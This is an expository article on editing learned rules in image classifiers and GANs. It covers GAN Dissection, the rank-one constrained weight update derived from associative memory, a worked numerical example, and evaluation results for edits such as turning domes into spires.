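# Rewriting learned rules in image classifiers and generative image networks

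## Generators, classifiers and CLIP, and what it means to edit a learned rule

Model editing is the practice of changing what a trained neural network does by altering its weights, without retraining it on a large new dataset. In computer vision, this work developed between 2020 and 2022. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) altered one layer of an image generator so that trees grew out of the church towers in every such image it produced. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the technique to networks that label photographs. Other researchers worked on CLIP, a model that compares pictures with written descriptions, and tried to stop it from naming the word on a sticker instead of the object underneath.

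These edits target a learned rule, meaning a regular dependence of a network's output on some content. For example, a generator may top towers with domes, or a classifier may give a lower "vehicle" score when there is snow under the vehicle. Such a rule forms during training and is stored somewhere among millions of weights, which other rules also use. Evaluating an edit therefore means checking whether it affects all the images it should and no others.

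### Feature vectors and convolutional layers

An image network is a stack of layers. Between two layers, the image is a grid of locations, each with a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each position in the list is a channel, or unit. A channel in an early layer of a classifier might respond to edges, while one in a deeper layer might respond to wheels.

A convolutional layer turns the feature vectors of one grid into the feature vectors of the next. Bau and colleagues give the example of a layer that takes in 512 numbers per location and puts out 256, with a 3×3 kernel (each input location influences a 3×3 patch of the output). The weights fill a 256×512×3×3 block, which one can reshape into an ordinary matrix W with 256×3×3 = 2,304 rows and 512 columns. For the feature vector k at one location the layer computes

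v = Wk

and v holds a 3×3 patch of output features. The layer overlays the patches from neighbouring locations and adds them up. Some nonlinear steps follow, such as shrinking all negative numbers.

The network applies the same W at every location of every image. If the vectors at tower tops tend to point in one direction of the 512-dimensional space, then changing how W maps that direction changes all tower tops at once. This is why editing weights can change a rule, and not just a single picture as editing pixels does. The 2020 editing method uses this property by treating W as a memory that links incoming vectors to outgoing ones.

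### Generators

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent code, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and its outputs provide the training signal for both networks. After training, researchers usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

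*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced Progressive GAN, one of two generators that recur in the editing literature. Its largest version starts from 512 random numbers, which the first layer turns into a 4×4 grid with 512 features at each location. Further layers repeatedly double the resolution, up to 1024×1024, while the number of features per location falls to 16. A last layer converts those features into red, green and blue values. The generator has 23.1 million trainable weights. Its name comes from the training schedule, which begins with 4×4 images and gradually adds layers for finer detail.

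StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, feeds the random code in differently. A small "mapping network" first transforms the code z into an intermediate code w. From w the generator derives a set of scales, or styles, for each layer, and these multiply the layer's convolution weights:

w′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · wᵢⱼₖ

Here sᵢ is the scale for input channel i, while j and k run over the output channels and the positions in the kernel. (The w with subscripts is a weight, not the code w.) A second step rescales the result to keep the size of the outputs steady. The weights applied therefore differ from image to image, but they are all computed from the same stored weights, so an edit to the stored weights affects every image the generator makes.

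### Classifiers and vision transformers

A classifier works in the opposite direction, taking an image and producing a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The standard training set is ImageNet, which has over 14 million images, though most work uses a subset of 1,000 classes with about 1,000 images each (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*). VGG16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers that combine features from the whole grid. A ResNet has more layers (50 in ResNet-50), grouped into blocks, and each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

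A vision transformer mostly does without convolution. It cuts the image into a grid of square patches, for example a 14×14 grid, and turns each patch into a vector. It also adds one vector, the class token, that doesn't correspond to any patch. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every vector, a head computes how much to take from each of the others, mixes them in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the vector. Information from the patches thus accumulates in the class token, which the model uses at the end as its summary of the image. Because the heads' contributions are added together, a researcher can measure or remove what one head contributed to the class token.

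### CLIP

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder, which may be a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes how training compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every text, producing an N×N table of similarities. Training raises the N similarities between matching images and texts and lowers the rest, working along both the rows and the columns.

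The result can classify images into categories that nobody trained it on. One writes a short description for each class, such as "A photo of a cow", and computes the text embeddings. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding lies closest to the embedding of the image:

predicted class = argmax over c of similarity(image embedding, text embedding of c)

This is zero-shot classification, and changing the list of classes requires only new text. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train that network. They also found that CLIP had learned a number of other tasks, including reading text in images. Typographic attacks exploit this ability with a misleading label.

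### Cows, grass, and why more data is an indirect remedy

Suppose that nearly all the cows in a training set stand on pasture. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce labeling errors, and on these photographs a feature that responds to grass helps almost as much as one that responds to the shape of a cow, so the network ends up using both. Its use of grass is a spurious association, because grass accompanies the correct label in the training data but does not define it. As a result, the network can mislabel a cow standing on a beach.

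Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave three such photographs to a commercial tagging service. For the one taken on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels, though one got "mammal". To measure the problem, they also built a test from the images of fixed wildlife cameras, each of which always photographs the same background. A classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the camera locations in its training data, and 41.04% wrong at new locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The background explains part of the failure, but even with most of the background removed, the error more than doubled at new locations, where the lighting and the camera's viewpoint had also changed.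 The benchmark is still in use, and *WildIng* (2026) reports accuracy on the same two kinds of location.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the effect of grass more directly by changing only its appearance in ImageNet photographs. VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25%, while its accuracy on "collie" did not change. Dependence on a background therefore varies by class, and it is hard to predict which classes have it.

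The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which here means collecting photographs of cows in other places and training the network further on them. Collecting them is awkward, but Santurkar and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that data specifies a rule only indirectly. The new photographs are labeled as cows, but the labels don't specify which features the network should stop using. The network can lower its error by relying more on shape, but it can also do so by linking sand to cows or by raising the score for "cow" on every image. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a car with wooden wheels. Fine-tuning on such cars doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognize a scooter or a truck with wooden wheels. An edit would target the wheel itself, so that the network treats any wooden wheel as it treats a standard one, whatever the vehicle.

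A drawback of direct editing is that someone must already know which rule is at fault and judge that it is at fault everywhere. Santurkar and colleagues concede that their snow edit, which teaches the network to disregard snow, may be the wrong change if some classes really depend on it.

### GAN Dissection

Researchers switched units off before anyone rewrote rules. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether anything inside a generator corresponds to a tree or a door, and whether it causes trees and doors to appear.

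They began by matching units to objects. For each unit, they marked the locations where it was strongly active, enlarged that map to the size of the image, and compared it with the output of a separate network that outlines objects. They scored each match by intersection over union, which is the area that both maps cover divided by the area that at least one covers. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes with a score of 0.34, and 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and layers from the tenth on tracked materials, edges and colours.

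A match is only a correlation, so the second step was to intervene. The researchers forced a set of units U to zero and generated the image again, then forced the same units to a high constant value and generated it once more. The average causal effect of U on an object class is the difference in how much of that class appears:

effect = E[class pixels with U forced on] − E[class pixels with U forced off]

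They searched for the sets of units with the largest effect. In a generator of conference rooms, zeroing 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, and zeroing other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. To repair a generator, a person picked out 20 units as sources of visual defects. Zeroing them lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14 on images where those units were active. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

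Tables and chairs, however, shrank and thinned out but rarely vanished. The researchers suggest this may be because the training data had no conference rooms without chairs. Forcing door units on in a church scene produced a door on a building, in a size and style that suited the wall, but not in the sky or on a tree, where later layers suppressed it. The network had evidently learned a rule about where doors may go, and Bau and colleagues listed how it works among their unanswered questions.

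Zeroing units can remove a kind of object, and forcing units on can add one at a chosen spot, but neither can make a generator put a tree wherever it would have put a dome. The later methods address this gap. Editing units is also imprecise, because one object depends on many units and a unit may serve several purposes. When Bau and his later co-authors tried to remove watermarks from generated churches, zeroing 30 units left much of the text at the bottom of the images, and zeroing 60 still left some while starting to distort the churches.

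### Three tests, and two meanings of "localized"

The same three tests apply to every edit. The first is whether it works on the image or images used to make it. The second is whether it generalizes to images, classes and variants that were not used to make it. The third is how much collateral change it causes, meaning any unintended change in behaviour.

An edit can pass the opening test by memorizing a single picture, so success there counts for little alone. For generalization, Santurkar and colleagues use a convenient measure. They take images that the classifier labelled correctly until someone altered them, for instance by giving the vehicle wooden wheels, and count the mistakes before and after the edit:

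errors corrected = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

The figure reaches 100% if the edit repairs every error and turns negative if it breaks more than it repairs. It is reported separately for the class that supplied the examples and for all other classes. The second figure is more informative because a method that helps with cars on wooden wheels but harms scooters has learned something about cars rather than about wooden wheels in general.

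Collateral change is harder to measure, because researchers find it only in the places they check. For generators, Bau and colleagues use LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (0 means no difference), to compare images before and after the edit outside the region that was meant to change. For classifiers, Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, so 0.25 points is 125 images, and an edit could still make the classifier get every image in two classes wrong without exceeding the limit.

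Researchers often call an edit "localized", which can mean either that few weights changed or that few behaviours changed. Bau and colleagues found that changing few weights can still affect many behaviours. To turn domes into trees, they tried training all the generator's weights, training one layer freely, and changing one layer only in a direction that their method prescribes. Outside the domes, the average LPIPS difference was 0.31 with all weights, 0.45 with one free layer, and 0.03 with the constrained layer, so training one layer freely did more damage than training all the weights. In two other edits, domes to spires and closed mouths to smiles, the free layer did somewhat less damage than full training (0.29 against 0.36, and 0.30 against 0.40), but still around ten times as much as the constrained layer.

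Even "few weights" can be misleading, because the constrained update may well change every entry of its matrix, about 1.2 million numbers in the 2,304×512 example above. It restricts the direction, so the layer's response changes only to the extent that an incoming feature vector has a component along that direction. At the other extreme, averaging a model's old weights with its fine-tuned ones can change every weight in the network, and only the second and third tests can show how much the model's behaviour changes as a result.

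## How one association stored in a generator's layer is overwritten

According to Liu and colleagues, the search for a generator's rules, and for a general way to change them, began when forcing units on failed to put a door in the sky. Bau's conference slides, *Rewriting Generative Networks* (2020), returned to the sky as "a difficult case", where the goal is to put a door in a patch of sky over a rooftop. For such an edit, a user has to specify a kind of place and a new appearance. The method that Bau and colleagues published the same year turns the place into a direction in feature space and the appearance into a target for one layer's output, then computes a weight change that links the two.

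### Matching a few examples and changing little else

Let G(z; θ₀) be the image that a generator with its original weights θ₀ makes from a latent code z. Someone picks a few codes z₁, z₂, … and prepares for each one an altered image x∗ᵢ that the generator ought to produce instead. The obvious approach is to look for weights θ that minimize

average over z of ℓ(G(z; θ₀), G(z; θ)) + λ · Σᵢ ℓ(x∗ᵢ, G(zᵢ; θ))

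where ℓ measures how different two images look. The average on the left grows when random images change, and the sum on the right grows when the generator misses the altered examples. The number λ sets the balance.

Bau and colleagues report that this approach does not produce a general rule. StyleGAN2 has about 30 million weights, enough to reproduce a handful of altered pictures while drawing similar content elsewhere as before. The objective favours this outcome because its left-hand term penalises any change to a random image, including the trees one wants on all the other towers. Taken literally, the objective is best met by a generator that draws trees on the towers in the altered examples and on no others.

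Their remedy starts with two restrictions. Only the weights W of a single layer may change, and the optimizer compares that layer's output features instead of finished images. If k stands for the features that enter the layer and f(k; W) for what the layer computes from them, the objective becomes

average over k of |f(k; W₀) − f(k; W)|² + λ · Σᵢ |v∗ᵢ − f(k∗ᵢ; W)|²

where v∗ᵢ holds the features that the layer should put out in response to k∗ᵢ. In the 2,304×512 example this still leaves about 1.2 million weights free, enough for the heavy collateral change that training one layer freely caused. So Bau and colleagues add a further restriction, which confines the change in W to one direction in the 512-dimensional space of inputs. Only 2,304 numbers then remain to be chosen. To find out which direction to allow, they went back to work on memory from the early 1970s.

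### Matrices as memories

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, described a way to store pairs of vectors in a matrix. One vector in each pair is the item to remember, v, and the other is the cue that should bring it back, the key k. Multiplying every component of v by every component of k gives a matrix, vkᵀ, and the memory is the sum of these matrices:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

To recall an item, one multiplies W by its key:

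Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σ over i ≠ j of vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

The result is the right item, scaled by the squared length of the key, plus interference from all the other items, which Kohonen called crosstalk. The crosstalk vanishes if the keys are orthogonal (kᵢ·kⱼ = 0 for every pair of different keys). Since each item is spread over the whole matrix, the memory tolerates missing elements. In a small simulation with 140 inputs and 4,000 randomly connected memory elements, Kohonen used part of a stored pattern as the key and got most of the pattern back.

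Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, independently reached the same rule from a model in which one group of neurons projects to another. If each synapse changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides, the synapses together store such a sum of products. Anderson also argued that, when the stored patterns are uncorrelated, storing each item along its own key gives the strongest response to the right key relative to the noise from the others.

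Feature vectors in a generator don't meet these conditions. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually orthogonal keys, and a single 32×32 grid of features already contains 1,024 vectors. Kohonen (1973), writing with Matti Ruohonen, removed the requirement. In place of the plain sum of products, they took the matrix with the smallest total squared error, Σ|vᵢ − Wkᵢ|². If the keys are linearly independent, recall is then perfect even when they are not orthogonal. With more keys than dimensions, the matrix gives the best approximation in the least-squares sense. Write K for the matrix whose columns are the keys and V for the matrix whose columns are the values. The best W satisfies the normal equation

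WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

which, as Kohonen and Ruohonen point out, is also what linear regression of the values on the keys gives. The matrix KKᵀ is the second-moment matrix, C. It is the sum of kkᵀ over all keys and records which directions the keys usually take.

Bau and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as a memory of this kind. In the reshaped matrix W, the feature vector that enters at one location is a key, and the patch of output features Wk is a value. Any convolution can be described this way, but whether the description is useful depends on what training has produced. In a StyleGAN2 trained on churches, they found that a key taken from one image closely matches the keys at similar places in other images. When the features at all other locations are set to zero, a single value produces a small arrangement of shapes.

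### Deriving the update

Suppose that the key k∗ should now retrieve a new value v∗, and that everything else should stay as close as possible to what it was. The new weights W₁ then have to minimize |V − WK|² subject to the condition

W₁k∗ = v∗

This is a least-squares problem with an equality constraint. One attaches the constraint to the error by means of a vector of unknown multipliers Λ, with one entry per output feature, and sets the derivative with respect to W to zero. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which applies the same update to language models, writes out the steps. They lead to

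W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

The old weights satisfy the normal equation, W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting it removes V:

(W₁ − W₀)C = Λk∗ᵀ

C is symmetric. If it is also invertible, which requires that the sampled keys span all 512 dimensions, one can multiply by its inverse:

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

It remains to find Λ. Applying both sides to k∗ and requiring the result to be v∗ gives

Λ = (v∗ − W₀k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

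The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the layer's current value, and the denominator is a single number. The update Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ multiplies a column of 2,304 numbers by a row of 512, so every row of the resulting matrix is a multiple of the same vector, and the matrix has rank one.

The edit adds Λ(d·k) to the layer's response to any key k, where d = C⁻¹k∗. The added pattern is always Λ, and only its strength varies with the key. A key orthogonal to d gives the same response as before the edit. A key whose product d·k is half that of k∗ receives half the change, and a key with a negative product receives the change in reverse. This type of edit has no boundary between places where it applies and places where it doesn't, unless later steps in the network create one.

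The direction d depends on the key and on C, but not on v∗. The same d can therefore be used to turn domes into trees, spires or anything else. C can be computed once per layer and reused. For Anderson's uncorrelated patterns, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so d points along k∗ and the formula reduces to the 1972 rule.

On the project page for their method, Bau and colleagues describe a rule as "a line of memory that can be rewritten freely", and add that one can change it dramatically while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. The algebra supports a weaker claim. Of all weight changes that store the new value, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the layer's outputs over the keys that make up C, and that smallest amount is

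|v∗ − W₀k∗|² / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The squared error that the edit adds to other associations may still be large. It quadruples when the gap between the old value and the new one doubles. It also grows when k∗ points in a direction that many keys share, because k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is then small. Changing what happens at a common kind of place is therefore bound to disturb other associations more than changing what happens at an unusual one.

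Bau explicitly assumes that a layer's job is to recall values with minimal error, so its weights satisfy the least-squares equation. This is a hypothesis about what training achieves, because nobody gave the layer a list of keys and correct values during training. The update doesn't depend on this hypothesis. If V is the layer's current outputs, W₀K, the normal equation holds automatically, and the constrained problem is to find the smallest change in those outputs. The hypothesis matters for the more ambitious idea that each direction of this kind is a slot where training has stored one rule.

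### A worked example

Take a memory with the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that each key retrieves itself. The edit should make (1,0) retrieve (0,1). Adding up kkᵀ over the three keys gives

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and C⁻¹ = ⅓ · [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

so that d = C⁻¹k∗ = (2/3, −1/3) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 2/3. The gap between the new value and the old one is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1, 1). Dividing it by 2/3 gives Λ = (−3/2, 3/2), and therefore

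W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 1/2], [1, −1/2]] = [[0, 1/2], [1, 1/2]]

For comparison, an update along k∗ itself, ignoring C, stores the new value and gives the weights [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

| Key | Value it should retrieve | After the update along C⁻¹k∗ | After the update along k∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0,1) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1/2, 3/2) | (0,2) |
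| Total squared error | | 1 | 2 |

Both updates store the new value exactly. The update along k∗ leaves (0,1) unchanged but applies the full change to (1,1), because (1,0) is one of that key's components. The update along C⁻¹k∗ tilts away from (1,1), so that key receives only half the change, but (0,1) receives an equal change of opposite sign because d·k is negative there. Errors are squared, so two half-sized errors add up to less than one full-sized error.

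C also depends on how often each key occurs. Suppose (1,1) occurs 100 times and the other two keys once each. The update along k∗ then produces a total error of 200, while the update along C⁻¹k∗ produces about 2 and leaves the value for (1,1) almost unchanged, at (0.99, 1.01). But the key (0,1), which the edit was not meant to affect, now retrieves (0.99, 0.01) and has almost completely lost its old value. "Minimal change" here means minimal on average over all the locations that went into C. A detail that appears in few images has little weight in that average, so the update can change it greatly while keeping common features such as sky and walls nearly the same.

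### Layers with nonlinear steps

The formula for Λ holds only if the layer's output is Wk and nothing more. In a real generator, the layer also adds biases, sets negative numbers to zero, normalizes, and scales features according to the image's style code. Neighbouring patches overlap as well, so the output at one position is a sum of contributions from up to nine keys. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the direction and give up the formula for the size. They fix d = C⁻¹k∗ and search numerically for

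Λ₁ = the Λ that minimizes |v∗ − f(k∗; W₀ + Λdᵀ)|

Their one-sentence justification for keeping d is that the form of the update restricts the rows of W and not its columns. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, proves a result that makes this reasoning more precise. Suppose some output features matter more than others to later layers, and a matrix G weights the errors accordingly. The weight change that stores the new value with the least weighted disturbance is the same for every positive semidefinite G. The best direction therefore depends only on the keys, not on how the rest of the network uses the output. However, the proof assumes the same G for all keys. In a real layer, a step that sets negative numbers to zero passes on different features at different locations, so C⁻¹k∗ is well motivated but not proven optimal.

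In practice Bau and colleagues mostly use projected gradient descent. The optimizer adjusts all of W for a while, to bring f(k∗; W) closer to v∗. A projection then strips from the accumulated change everything that does not lie along d:

W − W₀ becomes (W − W₀) · ddᵀ / (dᵀd)

The optimizer then continues from there. In their general description, they project after every step. In the experiments, they took 2,001 steps, projecting after every tenth and again at the end. Optimizing Λ directly searches the same set of weights, but in their comparisons it changed more of the image outside the target region. They do not explain the difference.

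*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses the closed formula instead, because the matrix it edits in the language model belongs to a fully connected layer, which has no overlapping patches.

### Several keys at once

A tree or a hat covers more than one location on the feature grid. The edit must then link a whole set of keys K∗ to a patch of output features V∗. Each key contributes a direction C⁻¹k∗ᵢ, and the update may combine them:

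W = W₀ + ΛDᵀ, where the columns of D are the directions d₁, d₂, …, d_S

Λ is now a matrix with one column for each direction, and the change has rank S at most. In the linear case there is again an explicit solution, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives for editing many facts at once in a language model:

W₁ − W₀ = (V∗ − W₀K∗)(K∗ᵀC⁻¹K∗)⁻¹K∗ᵀC⁻¹

With a single key, this reduces to the rank-one formula. With several, the matrix in the middle corrects for overlap between the edited keys, so that storing one value doesn't alter another. This matrix is invertible only if the keys are linearly independent. Two neighbouring locations in the middle of a dome may have almost the same key even though the pasted tree requires different features at each, and no linear map can send one key to two values. A numerical search for the closest match still works in such cases, but the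 exact formula fails.

More directions allow a closer match to the example, but they also restore some of the freedom that allowed overfitting. Bau and colleagues therefore usually reduce the set to one or a few directions, which they choose based on places the user marks as similar.

### From marked places to one direction

Suppose the user has marked the heads of four horses. Each marked location supplies a key. The method needs a direction that is typical of these keys and unusual for the rest of the keys in the layer. Averaging the marked keys would be a poor choice, because part of what they have in common is shared by nearly all keys in the layer.

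To find it, Bau and colleagues first whiten the keys, which means rescaling the space so that keys in general spread equally in every direction:

k′ = C^(−1/2) k

In the worked example, C stretches the direction (1,1) by a factor of 3 and leaves (1,−1) unchanged. Whitening shortens vectors along (1,1) by a factor of √3, and (1,0) becomes roughly (0.79, −0.21). The squared length of a whitened key is kᵀC⁻¹k, which also determined how much an edit disturbs the layer's other associations. Bau and colleagues interpret this quantity as information. If all the layer's keys followed a Gaussian distribution with second-moment matrix C, a key with a large kᵀC⁻¹k would be improbable and would take a longer message to record.

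They then look for the few directions that preserve as much of this information as possible. They use a standard method, collecting the whitened context keys in a matrix K′ and taking the eigenvectors of K′K′ᵀ with the largest eigenvalues. Multiplying these eigenvectors by C^(−1/2) once more turns them into directions for the update. With a single marked key, the top eigenvector is that whitened key, and the second multiplication gives C⁻¹k∗, up to length, so the procedure extends the original formula to a group of keys. In the example, multiplying (0.79, −0.21) by C^(−1/2) yields (2/3, −1/3), as before.

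The user chooses how many directions to keep. Bau and colleagues kept one to turn domes into trees, ten to turn domes into spires, and three to remove glasses from faces. Santurkar and colleagues, who adapted the update for classifiers, describe a slightly simpler method in which they multiply the top eigenvector of the selected keys by C⁻¹.

Zeroing a unit is also a rank-one change to W, because it removes one column. Its direction must follow a single channel and its size is fixed, whereas the rewriting method can use any direction in the 512-dimensional space and any Λ. If one allows only single-channel directions and models the channels as independent, the method's calculation selects the channels whose activity at the marked places is highest relative to their usual activity. Bau and colleagues used this score to choose the watermark units that they zeroed for comparison.

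### Copy, paste and context

Bau and colleagues built an interface that lets users make an edit in three gestures, without handling keys and matrices. Their main example puts hats on horses.

The user brushes over something to copy in a generated image, such as a rider's helmet. The program shrinks the brushed region to the resolution of the chosen layer's grid and collects the layer's output features there as the target values V∗. Next, the user pastes the helmet onto a horse's head in another generated image. The features that enter the layer at that spot are the keys K∗, so the pasted picture defines the association K∗ → V∗. Finally, the user marks the heads of a few more horses, and the program computes d from the keys at those places. Applying the change to StyleGAN2 takes about eight seconds on one graphics card.

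Copy and paste thus set the goal of the edit, while the context determines the direction of the update, and Bau writes that "the update direction d is the rule". The context can be just the one image that received the paste, but Bau and colleagues report that the edit generalizes better with several marked regions. The key from a single head mixes in its particular coat, background and angle, so marking more heads helps to isolate what they share.

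By choosing the context examples, the user also decides what counts as the same kind of place. If the examples are all heads of brown horses facing left, d may partly encode their colour or the way they face. This error would not be visible in the calculation. It would show up only in new images, as hats missing from white horses or present on brown cows.

The target V∗ consists of features from an image the generator made, so the user can put things the generator already draws into new places but also cannot use the interface to add an object it has never drawn. The edited model's images are still not just a reweighting of what it produced before. It draws hats on horses, which appeared in neither the training photographs nor the original generator's images.

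To illustrate these edits, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 random images and printed the twelve whose features score highest along d. This is a sensible way to show an edit at full strength, but it leaves out images with moderate scores, where the change is only partial. Those images would be more useful for judging how far a rule extends.

### Which layer to edit

The memory view suits some of the 14 convolutional layers in a StyleGAN2 for churches better than others. The method assumes that neighbouring locations act nearly independently, but a convolution can also combine them to compute an edge, a texture or a shape. In that case, what appears at one location depends on several keys together, so overwriting the value of one key won't reliably replace an object.

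To test this, Bau and colleagues keep a small patch of a layer's features, set the features everywhere else to zero, and let the remaining layers turn the result into an image. They then measure the Fréchet inception distance between patches rendered this way and patches of the same size cut from complete images. If a patch produces the same tower top with or without its surroundings, the surroundings contributed little.

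By this test, layers 6 to 11 are the most suitable in StyleGAN2, and layers 4 and higher in Progressive GAN. The edits to churches altered the seventh convolutional layer and those to faces the ninth. (In StyleGAN2 the numbering of feature grids runs one ahead of that of the convolutions, but both edited layers lie within the range on either count.)

The distance is an average over many patches, so a layer can pass while some kinds of content still depend heavily on their neighbours. A layer that passes may also be a poor place for an edit. The last layers of Progressive GAN pass, but *GAN Dissection* found that their units correspond to materials, edges and colours. A key in these layers may identify a patch of grey stone without distinguishing a dome from a wall, so an edit would probably change both. In the early layers, the grid is so coarse that one location covers a large part of the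 picture. The middle layers have keys specific enough to pick out a kind of object, and their values can be replaced largely independently of one another.

To edit the reflections that windows cast on kitchen tables, Bau and colleagues chose the layer differently. They ran the rank-one optimization separately at every layer of a Progressive GAN and kept the sixth, where the optimization came closest to the target.

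## Replacing domes, erasing watermarks and reversing reflections in image generators

Bau and colleagues tested their update on three tasks: replacing one object with another in all of a generator's images, erasing an unwanted pattern, and reversing a relation between two distant parts of a scene. They measured the replacements most thoroughly, using 10,000 generated images per edit. For several other edits, such as putting hats on horses, they published pictures without measurements.

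### Spires, trees and smiles

Two of the replacements use a StyleGAN2 trained on 126,000 photographs of churches. One turns domes into angular spires and the other turns them into trees. The third uses a StyleGAN2 trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and turns closed lips into open-mouthed smiles.

To score the church edits, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a kind of object, on each image before and after the edit. They measured success as the share of dome pixels that the network labeled after the edit as building, when the domes were replaced with spires, or as tree, when they were replaced with trees. For faces, they used a classifier to detect whether each one was smiling. They then masked out the domes or lips and used LPIPS to measure how much the rest of each image had changed.

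Bau and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning all weights and with fine-tuning one layer without constraints. They also compared it with editing the generated images directly, without changing the generator. In this approach, a program called Neural Best-Buddies finds matching points between the example and another image, and a warp based on those points moves the pasted spire, tree or mouth into place. They tried the approach with plain copying and with blending to soften the seams.

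In the table, each cell gives the success rate followed by the LPIPS difference outside the target region.

| Method | Domes to spires | Domes to trees | Smiling faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained update | 92.03%, 0.02 | 48.65%, 0.03 | 84.37%, 0.04 |
| Constrained, optimizing Λ directly | 80.03%, 0.10 | 59.43%, 0.13 | 87.44%, 0.14 |
| Constrained, direction from one image | 90.14%, 0.04 | 39.72%, 0.03 | 82.12%, 0.05 |
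| One layer, no direction constraint | 80.69%, 0.29 | 41.32%, 0.45 | 90.94%, 0.30 |
| All weights | 41.16%, 0.36 | 10.16%, 0.31 | 85.78%, 0.40 |
| Warped pixels, copied | 69.99%, 0.08 | 46.44%, 0.09 | 94.81%, 0.32 |
| Warped pixels, blended | 69.63%, 0.08 | 31.18%, 0.09 | 93.51%, 0.32 |
| Unmodified generator | | | 78.37% |

The spire edit is the clearest success. The constrained update changed more than twice as many dome pixels as fine-tuning all weights did, with one-eighteenth as much unintended change elsewhere in the image. But the label "building" also fits a flat roof or a plain wall, so an edit that only removed the domes could have scored just as well. The 92.03% score therefore shows that the domes are gone, but the evidence that peaked spires replaced them comes from the published pictures.

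For trees, the bias probably runs the other way, and 48.65% may be too low. The segmentation network was trained on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which trees rarely grow from towers, so it may have missed some of the trees in the edited images. *GAN Dissection* had already reported that such a network does poorly on images unlike its training set. When Bau and colleagues used it on the distorted bedrooms of an older generator, its output led them to label units as detectors of sky, ground and buildings. The figure is also based on pixels rather than domes, so it would be the same if half the domes had turned completely into trees or if every dome had turned halfway. A slender tree lowers the figure if it leaves sky where the dome used to bulge. The gap between 92% and 49% doesn't show that spires are the easier target, because the spire edit used ten directions and the tree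 edit used one.

The constrained update's weakest result was on smiles. The unmodified generator already drew 78.37% of faces smiling, which left 21.63 points to gain. The constrained update gained 6.00 points, while training one layer freely gained 12.57 and copying warped pixels gained 16.44. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method introduces smiles less aggressively than the baselines. But it changed the rest of the face far less, with a difference from the original of 0.04, compared with 0.30 or more for every baseline. Some of that difference may come from the smile itself, because a smile also moves the cheeks and eyes, and the mask covers only the lips.

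All these tests are easier than they look because Bau and colleagues ran StyleGAN2 with a truncation multiplier of 0.5, which halves the distance between each image's intermediate code and the average code. Truncation gives cleaner pictures with less variety, so the 10,000 images overrepresent typical churches and faces. If an edit failed on unusual buildings, those failures would have little effect on its average results.

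### What the direction constraint contributes

The most informative comparison in the table is between the constrained update and free training of a single layer, because it isolates the effect of constraining the update's direction. Without the constraint, collateral change was at least seven times as large in every edit. Free training produced more smiles, but it had a lower success rate on both dome edits, so on the churches it was worse by both measures.

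The comparison with fine-tuning all weights is harder to interpret. When Bau and colleagues describe this baseline, they mention only the part of the objective that matches the altered examples, not the part that penalizes changes in other images. If they left the penalty out, training didn't penalize changes to the rest of the church, so a large LPIPS difference is expected. The constrained update has no explicit penalty either, so the comparison shows how much protection the direction provides by itself. It doesn't show that the update beats fine-tuning with a well-chosen penalty or with fewer than the 2,001 steps they used.

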